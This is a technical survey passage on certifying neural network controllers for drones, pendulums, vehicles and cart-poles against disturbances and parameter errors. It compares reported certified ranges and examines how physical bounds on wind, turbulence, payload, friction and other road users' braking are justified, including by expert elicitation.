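In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) trained a unicycle controller twice, with weights of 0.05 and 4 on the volume of the computed reachable sets. The two controllers behaved almost identically in simulation, but the computed sets were much tighter with the larger weight. In this case, the larger weight mainly made the network easier for the verifier to bound.

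The training loss can also reward other properties, such as reaching a goal, avoiding obstacles or producing boxes that stop changing from one step to the next. In one unicycle test, the box computed for step 23 fitted inside the box for step 22, which proved that the step 22 box was invariant. That box was 5.5 units long and 1.0 wide, while the goal region was a square of side 1, so the proof shows that the vehicle stays near the goal but not that it stays inside it.

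Computing gradients directly also makes training faster. On the van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear test system, Chaudhury and colleagues' training took 44.5 seconds, compared with 187.6 seconds for an earlier method that estimated the gradients numerically. They also trained a controller for a quadrotor model with six state variables, and the computed reachable sets avoided two obstacles for 20 steps. All their experiments had uncertain starting states but no disturbance.

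Shen and Chou apply similar training to Taylor models on graphics processors. These models have a fixed size because the polynomial has only a linear part and at most a few quadratic terms. The network analysis receives and returns the linear part, which gives a joint bound on plant and network. For six coupled quadrotors with 72 state variables, 100 steps took 0.20 seconds. The position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from simulation.

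Training starts with a short horizon and lengthens it gradually, because an untrained network's reachable sets can grow so large that the gradients become useless. In tests on 1,000 starting sets, the trained models and controllers had substantially tighter reachable sets but performed slightly worse on their tasks.

Shen and Chou's reachable sets account for uncertainty only in the starting state. They added disturbances when they tested a planner that uses these sets, and under large disturbances it succeeded more often than a planner that didn't use the sets. These results come from individual runs and don't prove that the planner will succeed whenever there are disturbances. In several of the tests, the plant model used to compute the sets was a neural network trained on data.

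Harapanahalli and Coogan include a disturbance in training. For each face of a chosen polytope, they compute the worst outward speed s over every allowed disturbance w and add max(0, s + ε) to the loss, where ε is a small safety margin. The penalty is zero once the system moves inward at every face by at least that margin, leaving only the task loss. They used this method for the segway and the lines of vehicles.

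A penalty does not guarantee success, so the user still has to verify the finished controller. The user also has to choose the weights in the loss carefully. Chaudhury and colleagues' quadrotor loss has six terms, with weights ranging in magnitude from 0.05 to 500. If the weight on tight sets is too high, the controller may perform its task poorly. For a plant that is stable without control, the easiest network to bound is one whose output is constant, but it cannot correct deviations.

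### When the real loop amplifies the disturbance

Splitting, backward analysis and better coordinates can remove only the width that a tool adds to the reachable set. The true set may still grow, as it does for the plant x⁺ = 1.1x + u + w without control.

Retraining can help because it changes the loop, but only as far as the actuator allows. Suppose |u| can be at most 0.05. At the upper edge X of an invariant interval, the controller has to cancel both the plant's outward drift of 0.1X and the worst disturbance δ:

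0.1X + δ ≤ 0.05

An interval of up to X = 0.4 can be invariant when δ = 0.01, but the limit falls to 0.1 when δ = 0.04. The interval must also be at least as wide as the range of the disturbance, so X must be at least δ. Once δ exceeds about 0.045, the two conditions cannot both hold, and no controller can keep the state within any fixed bounds.

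## How much uncertainty has been certified so far?

A short formula gave the largest disturbance the one-state plant above can withstand. No such formula exists for a trained network controlling a nonlinear plant, so researchers have to search for the limit.

The user fixes the controller, the starting set and the specification, and writes the disturbance set as sW, where W has a fixed shape and s scales it. Enlarging the set can only add runs, so the specification holds for every s below some threshold and fails for every s above it. Bisection approximates this threshold by starting with one value of s that passes and one that fails. It repeatedly tests the midpoint and replaces the endpoint that had the same result. Ten tests shrink the interval about a thousandfold.

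Suppose the plant is again x⁺ = 1.1x + u + w with the controller u = −0.5x, and x starts at zero and must stay between −0.5 and 0.5 for ten steps. A constant disturbance at its limit is the worst case, and after ten steps it has moved x to 2.485 times that limit. Starting from 0, which passes, and 1, which fails, bisection runs as follows:

| Limit on w | Largest x | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.24 | Falsified |
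| 0.25 | 0.62 | Falsified |
| 0.125 | 0.31 | Verified |
| 0.1875 | 0.47 | Verified |
| 0.2188 | 0.54 | Falsified |

The threshold is therefore between 0.1875 and 0.2188, and its exact value is 0.201.

### The gap between proved and falsified sizes

Real tools also return "unknown". A tool that bounds the plant and the network of this loop separately computes a radius of 182 times the limit on w, so it proves the specification only up to 0.00275. The search for violating runs can also miss violations. If it tries only disturbances that reverse at every step, it finds none until w exceeds 0.5. The user then knows only that the threshold is between 0.00275 and 0.5.

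The certified range, the largest size proved, depends on both the method and the controller. A controller that tolerates more uncertainty can therefore have a smaller certified range. With the stronger controller u = −x, the true threshold rises from 0.201 to 0.45, but the range certified with separate bounds falls from 0.00275 to 0.00033.

When several quantities are uncertain, how much can be certified also depends on the shape of the uncertainty set. A search that scales the errors in mass and friction together gives one number, and the user cannot work out from it how large the friction error could be if the mass were known exactly.

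Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, measured both ends of the gap for a network that balances a pole on a cart. The uncertainty is an error in the measured pole angle, which can take any value within its limit at every reading over an infinitely long run. Many networks that scored perfectly in the training environment became unstable in longer simulations, so Wang and colleagues changed the reward to favour small deviations and control inputs.

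Their proof depends on finding a range that the measurements never leave. The algorithm starts with a candidate range, uses a neural network verifier to bound the network's output on that range, and calculates how far the plant can then move. If the resulting measurements all fall inside the candidate range, they can never leave it. Otherwise the algorithm enlarges the range and repeats the calculation, up to 200 times. A binary search over the measurement error finds the largest error for which this procedure succeeds.

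When the pole was allowed to deviate by 0.7 degrees, the search certified errors of up to 0.074 degrees on a linearized model of the cart-pole. For the same controller, an older test from robust control, which describes the network only by its largest slope, certified only 0.014 degrees. Allowing a larger deviation did not raise this limit. The slope was estimated by sampling and may have been too low, which would favour the older test.

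With errors of up to 0.07 degrees, a million steps of random testing moved the pole by at most 0.073 degrees, while a designed attack moved it by 0.44 degrees. The attack uses the linear model to calculate how an error at each moment affects the final angle, then chooses the signs of 2,500 errors so that they all push the angle the same way. This excites the loop's resonance, which random errors rarely do. The true worst case for errors of this size is therefore between 0.44 and 0.7 degrees, or six to ten times the largest deviation in the random test. For errors below 0.014 degrees, the proof and the attack gave nearly the same limit.

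Researchers rarely search over the size of the uncertainty. In most of the experiments below, they chose a size in advance and reported what they could prove at that size.

### Two uncertain benchmarks out of twelve

The ARCH-COMP competition has not measured certified ranges. Sasaki and colleagues define the systems under test by x′ = f(x, u), which includes neither a disturbance nor an uncertain parameter. Only two of the twelve benchmarks go beyond this form. The unicycle includes an acceleration error, and VerticalCAS includes the pilot's choices.

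The other ten benchmarks fix every plant parameter at an exact value and include no disturbances. In the cruise-control benchmark, the car in front always brakes with the same command of −2, although another driver's braking is clearly uncertain. The cart-pole benchmark fixes the pole's mass at 0.08 kg, its length at 0.41 m and its friction coefficient at 0.0021. The airplane benchmark sets the mass, all three moments of inertia and gravity to 1. These values do not describe a particular aircraft, so there is no measurement from which to derive an interval.

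The unicycle results also cover only one size of error. Sasaki and colleagues report no search over other sizes. At the tools' reported speeds, a bisection with ten tests would take one or two minutes if larger errors needed no extra splitting.

### Small errors in many coefficients

The 2 percent errors in Harapanahalli and Coogan's segway example apply to eleven numbers in the equations of motion, such as 68.4 and 208.3, not to masses or lengths. An error in one mass could change several of these numbers at once, and the proof covers that error only if none of them changes by more than 2 percent.

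To get tighter bounds, Harapanahalli and Coogan split each error range at zero, which gives 2,048 combinations. For every face of the polytope, they use interval arithmetic to bound the outward speed for each combination and take the largest bound. Since the check includes every combination at every point on the boundary, it also covers errors that vary.

The neural network controlling the segway has two hidden layers of 32 neurons and learned to imitate a standard linear controller. Training took 11.4 seconds after 139 seconds of compilation, and produced a certified invariant polytope with a volume of 0.00152. FI-ODE, the older sampling-based method, took 2,758 seconds and certified a volume of 0.158. The polytope is therefore about 100 times smaller in volume than FI-ODE's region, or about 4.7 times narrower in each direction, since the segway has three state variables.

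Neither number measures the largest region that could be certified for a given controller. Harapanahalli and Coogan fixed the size and shape of their polytope before training, and the two methods trained different networks. The polytope fills only about four millionths of the region on which the network learned to imitate the linear controller. That region covers tilts of up to 90 degrees and speeds of up to 5.

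Their second experiment, the line of vehicles with a 10 percent error in each acceleration, shows how the method scales. Training with certification succeeded for lines of 4 to 28 vehicles, or 8 to 56 state variables:

| Vehicles | State variables | Compilation | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 36 s | 7 s |
| 10 | 20 | 64 s | 58 s |
| 16 | 32 | 128 s | 170 s |
| 22 | 44 | 264 s | 408 s |
| 28 | 56 | 478 s | 1,040 s |

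All the vehicles share one network. Every third vehicle measures its own position and velocity, while the others measure only their motion relative to their neighbours.

The 10 percent error probably adds little to the difficulty of this problem, which lies in coordinating many vehicles that have only relative measurements. The vehicles with the tightest limits must keep their position p and velocity v within 0.1 of the target and the sum p + v within 0.08. The most demanding point is p = −0.02 and v = 0.1, where a vehicle has to brake at 0.1 or more to keep the sum from growing. If the brakes deliver 10 percent less than commanded, the vehicle needs a command of 0.111 instead of 0.1, far below the actuator's limit of 10.

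These controllers were trained only to satisfy the invariance condition. The result shows that certification is possible with 56 state variables, but not how much performance a useful controller would have to give up to be certified.

### A pendulum with a fixed disturbance and a growing region

One can also fix the uncertainty and search for the largest region in which the guarantee holds. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* does this for a pendulum whose motor can deliver at most 0.75 N·m, just enough to hold the pendulum horizontal. In the first experiment, an unknown torque of up to 10 percent of that limit acts on the pendulum. In the second, the motor's torque can differ from the command by up to 25 percent.

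The certificate uses a function V of the state that resembles an energy and is zero at the equilibrium. The certified region consists of all states with V ≤ ρ. Two conditions have to hold for every state in it and every allowed disturbance:

- The next state is also in the region.
- V rises by no more than a set amount, which depends on the disturbance and the state in the first experiment and is zero in the second.

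Training adjusts V, and optionally the controller, using random states and the worst violations found by gradient search. The weights are then frozen, and bisection searches for the largest ρ. Each test runs a fast gradient search for violations, then attempts a proof with α,β-CROWN.

Bisection on a region needs more care than bisection on a disturbance, because the disturbance sets a minimum size for any invariant set. The values of ρ that pass can therefore have a lower limit as well as an upper one, so the search has to start from a value that passes.

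These are the certified areas, in radians times radians per second:

| Method | 10% torque disturbance | 25% gain error |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequalities | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| α,β-CROWN, before training | 8.2 | 6.0 |
| α,β-CROWN, after training V | 10.8 | 7.1 |
| α,β-CROWN, after training V and the controller | 12.5 | 8.1 |

The first two rows use the same controller and a quadratic V and differ only in the proof method, yet the certified area under the torque disturbance grows by a factor of 51. The area is smaller with matrix inequalities because that method replaces the sine and the motor's limit with sectors. Training the controller as well as V adds only another 16 percent to the area.

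Which uncertainty looks worse depends on the method. The matrix inequalities give a smaller region under the torque disturbance than under the gain error, whereas α,β-CROWN gives the opposite order.

A rough calculation supports the second order. Gravity exerts a torque of 0.736 sin θ N·m on the pendulum. If 0.075 of the motor's 0.75 N·m has to cancel the disturbance, the motor can hold a still pendulum up to about 67 degrees from upright. If the motor delivers 25 percent less than commanded, it provides at most 0.5625 N·m and can hold the pendulum only up to about 50 degrees. The gain error removes less torque than the disturbance for commands below 0.3 N·m, but the edge of the region depends on the motor's full torque. Part of the difference between 12.5 and 8.1 is therefore physical, and better software could not remove that part.

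For the trained controller under the torque disturbance, α,β-CROWN proved an area of 12.5, slightly less than the 13.1 up to which the gradient search found no violation. A violation at a larger area would rule out that V, but another function might still certify the same controller.

The better proofs took longer to produce. Solving the matrix inequalities took about two seconds, while training and verification took 32 minutes for the torque disturbance and 115 minutes for the gain error.

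The reported areas have three limitations. The controller has two internal state variables, and each area is a projection that includes a pendulum state if it is certified together with at least one internal state. A pendulum that starts inside the area with a different internal state may not be covered. α,β-CROWN examines a box of states found by sampling the region and adding a small margin, so the proof is complete only if that box contains the whole region. The proof also applies to a discrete-time approximation of the plant, with steps of 0.01 seconds.

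The first experiment also certifies that the disturbance is amplified by at most a factor of 100. For a constant disturbance of 0.075 N·m, this allows a root-mean-square deviation of up to 7.5, a bound so loose that it is almost uninformative for a pendulum. For lasting disturbances, the useful part of the guarantee is that the pendulum never leaves the region.

The 25 percent gain error, which allows gains between 0.75 and 1.25, corresponds to masses between 20 percent below and 33 percent above the nominal value. The certificate does not account for the effect of the mass on the friction term.

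### Guaranteed gain and phase margins

Engineers have long described robustness by two margins. The gain margin is the factor by which the plant's response to a command can grow or shrink before the loop becomes unstable. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop can tolerate, measured as an angle in the cycle of an oscillating signal. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* points out that US aviation regulations use such margins, but that a loop with large gain and phase margins can still become unstable if gain and phase both change slightly at the same time.

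A disk margin covers simultaneous changes. In its symmetric form, it multiplies the command by

(1 + δ/2) / (1 − δ/2), with |δ| < α

where δ is a complex number, so the factor can change both size and phase. Setting δ to −α and α gives the range of pure gain changes, from (2 − α)/(2 + α) to (2 + α)/(2 − α). The paper trains neural controllers with a guaranteed α of 0.353, for which the gain can be anywhere from 0.70 to 1.43 times its nominal value, or the phase can shift by 20 degrees. It also extends the margin from constant factors to errors that are nonlinear or vary over time.

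To keep the guarantee during training, the algorithm checks the margin after each ordinary reinforcement learning step, which improves the reward. If it cannot certify the margin for the new weights, it replaces them with nearby weights for which it can.

The test system is a cart carrying a flexible rod. Two networks without a guarantee earned a reward of about 3,000 out of a possible 4,000, the network with the guaranteed margin earned about 2,250, and a linear controller with the same guarantee earned about 1,500. On this task, the network with the guarantee earned about a quarter less than the networks without one, but about 50% more than the linear controller.

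The certified plant has a rigid rod and no limit on the force, while the simulated rod bends and the simulated motor saturates at 20 N. The guarantee therefore carries over to the flexible rod only if bending has no more effect than the errors the disk allows, which would need a separate proof. The value of 0.353 was a training requirement. Bisecting on α with the same test gives the largest α that a finished controller tolerates, as the paper notes.

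### Wind on drones

Certificates for uncertain forces on drones are more recent. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, study plants of the form

x′ = f(x, u) + G d, with ‖d‖ ≤ ε(x)

The disturbance d can vary over time, and its bound ε can depend on the state. If a parameter error is treated as an additive disturbance and disappears at the target, the user can choose an ε that disappears there too, whereas a fixed positive bound would overstate the error.

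The method trains a controller together with a function V that has to decrease along every run. The worst disturbance is the one that raises V fastest, and its effect has a simple formula, so the condition to check is

∇V · f(x, π(x)) + ‖Gᵀ∇V‖ ε(x) < 0

The verifier does not have to search over d. Under a lasting disturbance, V cannot keep decreasing all the way to the target, so the decrease condition applies only outside a small ball around the target. Every run that starts in the certified region eventually enters a neighbourhood of this ball and stays there.

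Wei and colleagues tested six systems, including a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. For the quadrotor, the horizontal wind term is at most 0.003 in the model's units, and the ball has a radius of 0.12. The quadrotor's final distance from the target can be somewhat larger than 0.12, because the region where it settles has to contain the whole ball. Their introduction mentions unknown loads and friction on robot arms as a motivation, but the framework can only represent such errors as additive disturbances.

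In *Neural-NPV Control*, Niloy, Hallmark and colleagues (2026) train a controller for a quadrotor with three varying parameters, but they let it measure the parameters during flight and limit how fast these can change. This is easier than handling an unknown wind, because the controller can adjust as soon as a parameter changes. The result is also not a certificate, because the first stage of training can stop when fewer than 1 percent of the samples violate the stability condition, and the finished controller is evaluated empirically. To find the worst parameter values for each state, the program tries 27 combinations on a grid. Niloy and colleagues argue that this is enough because V changes at a limited rate between grid points, but they would need a number for that rate to bound the error.

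Other drone results do not specify how large the unknown forces can be. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, verified a region for a quadrotor with ten state variables in which neighbouring runs converge. This convergence limits how far a disturbance can push the system, so the region is a good basis for a robustness proof, but someone still has to choose a disturbance and calculate its effect. Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, studied small gliders that drift on the wind like seeds. They found that the training methods they tested improved robustness but were "limited in scope and usefulness".

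The largest drone system, Shen and Chou's six coupled quadrotors, has an error of 0.05 in each starting position and velocity, but no wind or uncertain mass.

### Which results can be compared

The table lists the main certified results, including Julian and Kochenderfer's result for the mountain car. "No limit" means the guarantee holds for all time.

| System | Uncertain quantity | Size | Constant or varying | Horizon | Region |
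|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle (competition) | Acceleration error | ±0.0001 | Constant in JuliaReach's proof | 10 s | Small starting box |
| Cart-pole, linearized | Error in measured angle | ±0.074° | Varying | No limit | Angle stays within 0.7° |
| Mountain car | Push on the car | ±25% of engine power | Varying | Until the car reaches the top | All starting states |
| Segway | Eleven coefficients | ±2% each | Varying | No limit | Volume 0.00152 (FI-ODE: 0.158) |
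| Line of 4 to 28 vehicles | Acceleration of each vehicle | ±10% of the command | Varying | No limit | Positions within 0.1 to 0.9 of the target |
| Pendulum | Added torque | ±10% of motor limit | Varying | No limit | Area 12.5 |
| Pendulum | Gain of the motor | ±25% | Varying | No limit | Area 8.1 |
| Cart with rigid rod | Gain or phase of the input | 0.70 to 1.43, or 20° | Varying | No limit | All states, with no force limit |
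| Quadrotor in a plane | Horizontal wind term | ±0.003 | Varying | No limit | Settles near a ball of radius 0.12 |

Only the uncertainty sizes in the cart-pole and mountain-car rows come from testing how much the proof could handle. The other sizes were chosen without such a test, so the segway result, for example, does not show that the proof would fail at 3 percent.

Comparisons are safest when the methods are applied to the same controller under the same uncertainty. The cart-pole figures (0.074 degrees against 0.014) and the pendulum figures (8.2 against 0.16) meet this condition, so their differences come from the proof method alone. The two segway volumes reflect differences in both training and proof method. The two pendulum rows share a plant but differ in uncertainty, performance requirement and trained controller.

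The percentages in different rows measure different things. The pendulum's added torque is given as a percentage of the motor's limit, while the vehicles' error is given as a percentage of the command. The gain ranges for the pendulum and the cart do use the same unit, and the cart's is wider. But the cart's model is linear, has no force limit and stays where it is without control, while the pendulum falls over and its motor is barely strong enough to hold it against gravity.

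## Where do the disturbance and parameter bounds come from?

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers chose the size of the uncertainty themselves and seldom explained the choice. For a real machine, an engineer has to justify each bound using physics, standards, measurements or expert judgement.

### Sizes without a stated reason

Sasaki and colleagues limit the acceleration error in the unicycle benchmark to 0.0001. The first pendulum experiment in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* limits the unknown torque to a tenth of the motor's maximum, without linking it to any particular cause. Wei and colleagues use 0.1 for three test systems, as a torque in N·m for a pendulum, a turning rate in radians per second for a unicycle, and a unitless number for an abstract system with three state variables. None of these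 five descriptions gives a reason for the size of the bound. The 0.1 looks like a convenient round number, since Wei and colleagues use it for three different quantities.

The bounds differ considerably in physical terms. If the unicycle's units are metres and seconds, a road that rises by one centimetre per kilometre is enough to reach the disturbance bound of 0.0001. The external torque on Wei and colleagues' pendulum is about 1 percent of the largest torque that gravity exerts on it, compared with 10 percent in the other pendulum experiment. Neither pendulum represents a particular machine, so nobody can say which figure is more realistic.

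Arbitrary sizes are good enough for comparing tools, because every tool gets the same problem, but they can't support a claim about a machine. Wei and colleagues point out that their guarantee is exactly as strong as the bound on the model's error, and holds only with high probability if the bound does. They leave finding that bound outside the scope of their paper. Shen and Chou likewise take the size of the disturbance as given when they state their training problem.

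Measured data can also supply the model or the bound. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis Using Matrix Perturbation Theory* (Xie, Fawzy and colleagues, 2026) uses data because accurate models are often unavailable or expensive. *Neural Barriers* (2026) computes an error bound from flights of a 38-gram drone in a 7.62 m/s wind generated by fans.

### From wind speed to force

For wind, a short calculation gives a bound. Air moving at speed v relative to a drone pushes on it with a force of

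F = ½ ρ S v²

where ρ is the density of the air and S is the drag area, the frontal area multiplied by a drag coefficient. The competition's quadrotor has a mass of 1.4 kg. Suppose its drag area is 0.02 m² and the air has its usual sea-level density of 1.225 kg/m³:

| Airspeed | Force | Acceleration | Tilt needed to hold position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 0.31 N | 0.22 m/s² | 1.3° |
| 10 m/s | 1.2 N | 0.88 m/s² | 5.1° |
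| 15 m/s | 2.8 N | 1.97 m/s² | 11.4° |

The force grows with the square of the drone's speed relative to the air, so it is 2.25 times as large at 15 m/s as at 10 m/s. A drone flying at 5 m/s into a 10 m/s wind therefore needs the bound for 15 m/s.

Errors in the other quantities multiply together. Air at −20 °C is about 14 percent denser than standard air, and the drag area might be 20 percent larger than estimated. Together, these differences would raise the last acceleration from 1.97 to 2.69 m/s².

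The same formula can convert a published bound back into a wind speed. Wei and colleagues limit the horizontal wind term on their planar quadrotor to 0.003. If this bound is an acceleration in m/s², it corresponds to a wind of about 0.6 m/s on the 1.4 kg drone.

The disturbance bounds also depend on the wind's direction. If the drone hovers in a wind that always blows from the west at 5 to 15 m/s, its acceleration from the wind is between 0.22 and 1.97 m/s² towards the east. A symmetric interval from −1.97 to 1.97 m/s² is more than twice as wide and allows the wind to reverse instantly at full strength. An engineer can instead model the wind's effect as a constant acceleration of 0.88 m/s² plus a varying part between −0.66 and 1.09 m/s².

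The formula still needs a maximum wind speed, which can't be derived from physics. An operator can set one by forbidding flights when the wind, including gusts, exceeds 10 m/s. The disturbance set then covers only the wind during permitted flights. The wind can strengthen after take-off, so the bound used in the proof has to be somewhat higher than the take-off limit.

### Payload, tolerances and tyre friction

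If the 1.4 kg drone may carry a parcel of up to 0.2 kg, its total mass lies between 1.4 and 1.6 kg. If the controller supplies only enough thrust for the empty drone to hover, the fully loaded drone accelerates downward at 1.23 m/s², which is more than the sideways acceleration from a 10 m/s wind.

The parcel also changes how much the wind accelerates the drone. The extra mass reduces the acceleration, but if the parcel adds 0.005 m² of drag area, the acceleration at 15 m/s rises from 1.97 to 2.15 m/s². A wind bound derived for the empty drone would then be too small for the loaded one.

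For manufactured parts, the parameter range depends on how many machines the proof has to cover. Someone who owns one pendulum can weigh the 0.5 kg ball to within 1 gram and measure the 0.5 m beam to within 1 millimetre. Both errors are 0.2 percent, so the torque coefficient 1/(mL²) is known to within about 0.6 percent. A manufacturer that installs the same network in a thousand pendulums needs a range that covers production tolerances and wear over the pendulums' lifetime.

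Tyre friction depends on the road as well as the tyre. On a level road, a car that brakes with its tyres alone can decelerate at no more than μg, where μ is the friction coefficient. If μ is 0.8 on a dry road and 0.4 on a wet one, the limits are 7.8 and 3.9 m/s², and the shortest stopping distances from 50 km/h are 12 and 25 metres. The surface can change within a few metres, so the analysis has to allow μ to vary during the run.

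### Gust rules for large aircraft

Aviation rules specify wind speeds that might serve as disturbance bounds. The US rule for large aircraft, eCFR's *§ 25.341 Gust and turbulence loads*, sets reference gusts of 56 ft/s (17.1 m/s) at sea level, 44 ft/s (13.4 m/s) at 15,000 feet and 20.86 ft/s (6.4 m/s) at 60,000 feet. These are equivalent airspeeds, adjusted for the thinner air at altitude. At the aircraft's design dive speed, the reference gusts are half as strong.

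Manufacturers use these numbers to calculate the loads on each part of the aircraft's structure, and so how strong it has to be. FAA's *Dynamic Gust Loads* (2014), the US aviation regulator's guidance on the rule, describes them as load conditions for the airplane and its engines. They are not limits on the wind that a flight controller might encounter.

The rule also prescribes the shape of the gust. Its speed rises smoothly to a peak and falls again:

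U(s) = (U_max/2)(1 − cos(πs/H))

Here s is the distance the aircraft has flown into the gust, and H is the distance to the peak. Manufacturers have to try enough values of H between 30 and 350 feet (9 to 107 metres) to find the worst one for each load. An aircraft flying at 200 m/s reaches the peak after 0.05 to 0.5 seconds, while a drone at 10 m/s takes 0.9 to 11 seconds.

A reachability tool could represent such a gust by treating H as a constant but unknown parameter. This allows far fewer gusts than an interval W with the same peak, which also includes sudden jumps and repeated reversals. But the proof does not cover real wind that jumps or reverses.

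For the 1.4 kg drone, the sea-level figure gives an acceleration of about 2.5 m/s². This is useful to compare with the other estimates, but it is a poor justification for a bound because the rule covers large aircraft in level flight, and a small drone may fly between buildings.

### Turbulence has no largest value

Flight simulators often use random turbulence instead of single gusts. MathWorks' *Dryden Wind Turbulence Model (Continuous)* describes a common version based on the military specification MIL-F-8785C and its successor handbooks. The software passes random noise through filters that give the gusts realistic strengths at each frequency. The model treats the turbulence as a frozen pattern that the aircraft flies through, so it is valid only if the wind is slow compared with the aircraft's ground speed. This excludes a hovering drone, whose ground speed is zero.

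If the noise is Gaussian, so is the wind speed that comes out of the filters. A Gaussian quantity can take any value, although large ones are rare, so no bounded set W contains it with certainty. Engineers often cut it off at three standard deviations, or "three sigma". An independent reading falls outside that limit with a probability of only 0.27 percent, but among 1,000 readings, the chance that at least one does is

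1 − 0.9973¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 93 percent

The competition's quadrotor reads its state ten times per second, so its 5-second run contains 50 readings and an hour of flight contains 36,000. The chance of leaving the limit at least once depends strongly on the length of the flight:

| Limit | One reading | 50 readings | 1,000 readings | 36,000 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 sigma | 0.27% | 13% | 93% | Almost 100% |
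| 4 sigma | 0.0063% | 0.32% | 6.1% | 90% |
| 5 sigma | 0.00006% | 0.003% | 0.06% | 2.0% |

Real gusts last longer than a tenth of a second, so neighbouring readings tend to be similar. For Gaussian turbulence, this can only lower the chance that at least one reading exceeds the bound, so the table gives upper limits on that chance. The wind could still briefly exceed the bound between two readings.

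If the wind leaves W, the proof no longer applies to that flight, but the drone does not necessarily crash. If the model is otherwise correct, the probability of violating the specification is therefore at most the probability that the wind leaves W. A proof that covers a full hour with a five-sigma limit would bound the risk at about 2 percent, far above the aviation requirement of at most one failure in 10⁹ flight hours. Meeting that requirement would take a limit of about 7.6 sigma, and few people would trust a Gaussian model so far from ordinary weather.

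Wider limits also enlarge the disturbance quickly. With a mean wind of 10 m/s and a standard deviation of 1.5 m/s, widening them from three to five sigma raises the highest wind speed from 14.5 to 17.5 m/s. The drone's largest acceleration rises by 46 percent, from 1.84 to 2.68 m/s².

The rule for large aircraft also sets a limit that turbulence can exceed. For continuous turbulence at sea level, the limit is 90 ft/s. For aircraft with strongly nonlinear behaviour, the rule prescribes turbulence with a root-mean-square speed of 40 percent of the limit, so the limit is 2.5 standard deviations. Gaussian turbulence of that strength exceeds the limit, in either direction, about 1.2 percent of the time.

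### Assumptions about other road users

A self-driving car needs bounds on how other road users behave. The standard IEEE 2846-2022 defines a minimum set of assumptions about their "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour. For a car that follows another, the assumption is a limit on how hard the leading car brakes. According to the scope statements on the working group's page (*WG*), the standard excludes errors in perception and prediction and does not guarantee that the overall system is safe. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, gives guidance on choosing and validating the values.

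*Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) took values from almost three hours of drone video of a university campus in Aachen, where the speed limit is 50 km/h. A program found every case of a given situation and recorded the largest value. Among 328 cases of a car following another vehicle, the hardest braking was 2.01 m/s². The lead car in the competition's cruise-control benchmark brakes with a command of −2, so it brakes about as hard as the hardest-braking car in this data.

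In an emergency, drivers can brake far harder than the observed maximum of 2.01 m/s². A car travelling at 50 km/h needs 48 metres to stop at that rate, but only about 12 if it uses the full friction of a dry road. A following car that relied on the observed maximum could therefore have about 36 metres less room to stop than planned.

The largest value in a sample is a weak bound even for ordinary traffic. If the cases are independent and conditions stay the same, each of n + 1 cases is equally likely to contain the hardest braking. The chance that the next case exceeds the maximum of the first n is 1/(n + 1), or about 0.3 percent for n = 328. The chance that at least one of the next 328 cases exceeds it is 50 percent. The data include only 17 cases with a motorcycle in front, so the next such case has about a 6 percent chance of exceeding the maximum of those 17.

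Some of the extracted values are doubtful for other reasons. The maximum sideways speed for cyclists riding next to the car is zero, although their sideways position varies by up to 0.66 metres. A proof that uses that bound would not cover a cyclist who swerves. The top speed for pedestrians crossing the road is 8.24 m/s, or about 30 km/h, which could be a sprint or a tracking error.

### How often experts' intervals miss

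Some quantities, such as the drag area of an unbuilt drone, have neither a formula nor data. Their bounds can come from expert elicitation, which means using formal procedures to obtain and combine experts' judgements (Colson and Cooke, 2018, *Expert Elicitation*). These judgements are hard to check because people ask for them when other information is missing. One remedy is to include calibration questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn.

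Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues, in *Improving expert forecasts in reliability*, describe an exercise for the Australian Department of Defence, which wanted to predict how many aircraft of a new type it would lose. The experts worked in several steps:

1. Each expert privately gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best estimate, and a percentage for how likely the interval was to contain the truth.
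2. The analysts stretched or shrank each interval so that it stood for 90 percent confidence.
3. The experts saw each other's answers and discussed their reasons with a facilitator.
4. Each expert privately gave a second set of answers.
5. The analysts combined the answers into one probability distribution.

The second step matters for a safety bound. Suppose an expert puts the drone's drag area between 0.015 and 0.025 m², with a best estimate of 0.02 m² and 60 percent confidence. Stretching the interval around the best estimate by a factor of 90/60 gives 0.0125 to 0.0275 m². The upper limit on the acceleration in a 10 m/s wind then rises from 1.09 to 1.20 m/s².

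Before the discussion, a typical expert's 90 percent intervals contained the true value for only 5 of the 14 calibration questions, or 36 percent. Intervals from the combined distribution, which weighted every expert equally, contained it for 13 of the 14, or 93 percent, but were about twice as wide. The discussion helped eight of the nine experts, whose intervals typically contained two or three more true values in the second round. Experience and self-rated expertise did not predict who did well.

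The group had only nine experts, after the analysts excluded eleven others who had seen or already knew some of the answers. *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* combines three studies in health and ecology that used the same four questions. Experts in those studies did better, with 80 percent intervals that contained the truth 68 percent of the time.

Even a calibrated 90 percent interval is a poor substitute for a worst-case bound. The segway model has eleven uncertain coefficients. If each had an independent 90 percent interval, the probability that all eleven coefficients would lie within their intervals would be 0.9¹¹, or 31 percent. If each interval were right only 36 percent of the time, that probability would be about one in 80,000. Raising it to 99 percent would require a confidence of about 99.9 percent for each interval.

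Analysts can also make a bound too narrow by the way they combine experts' intervals. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) give the example of two experts, one with an interval of 0 to 1 and the other with an interval of 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, a range that both experts consider unlikely. Averaging their probability distributions instead spreads the probability over 0 to 11.

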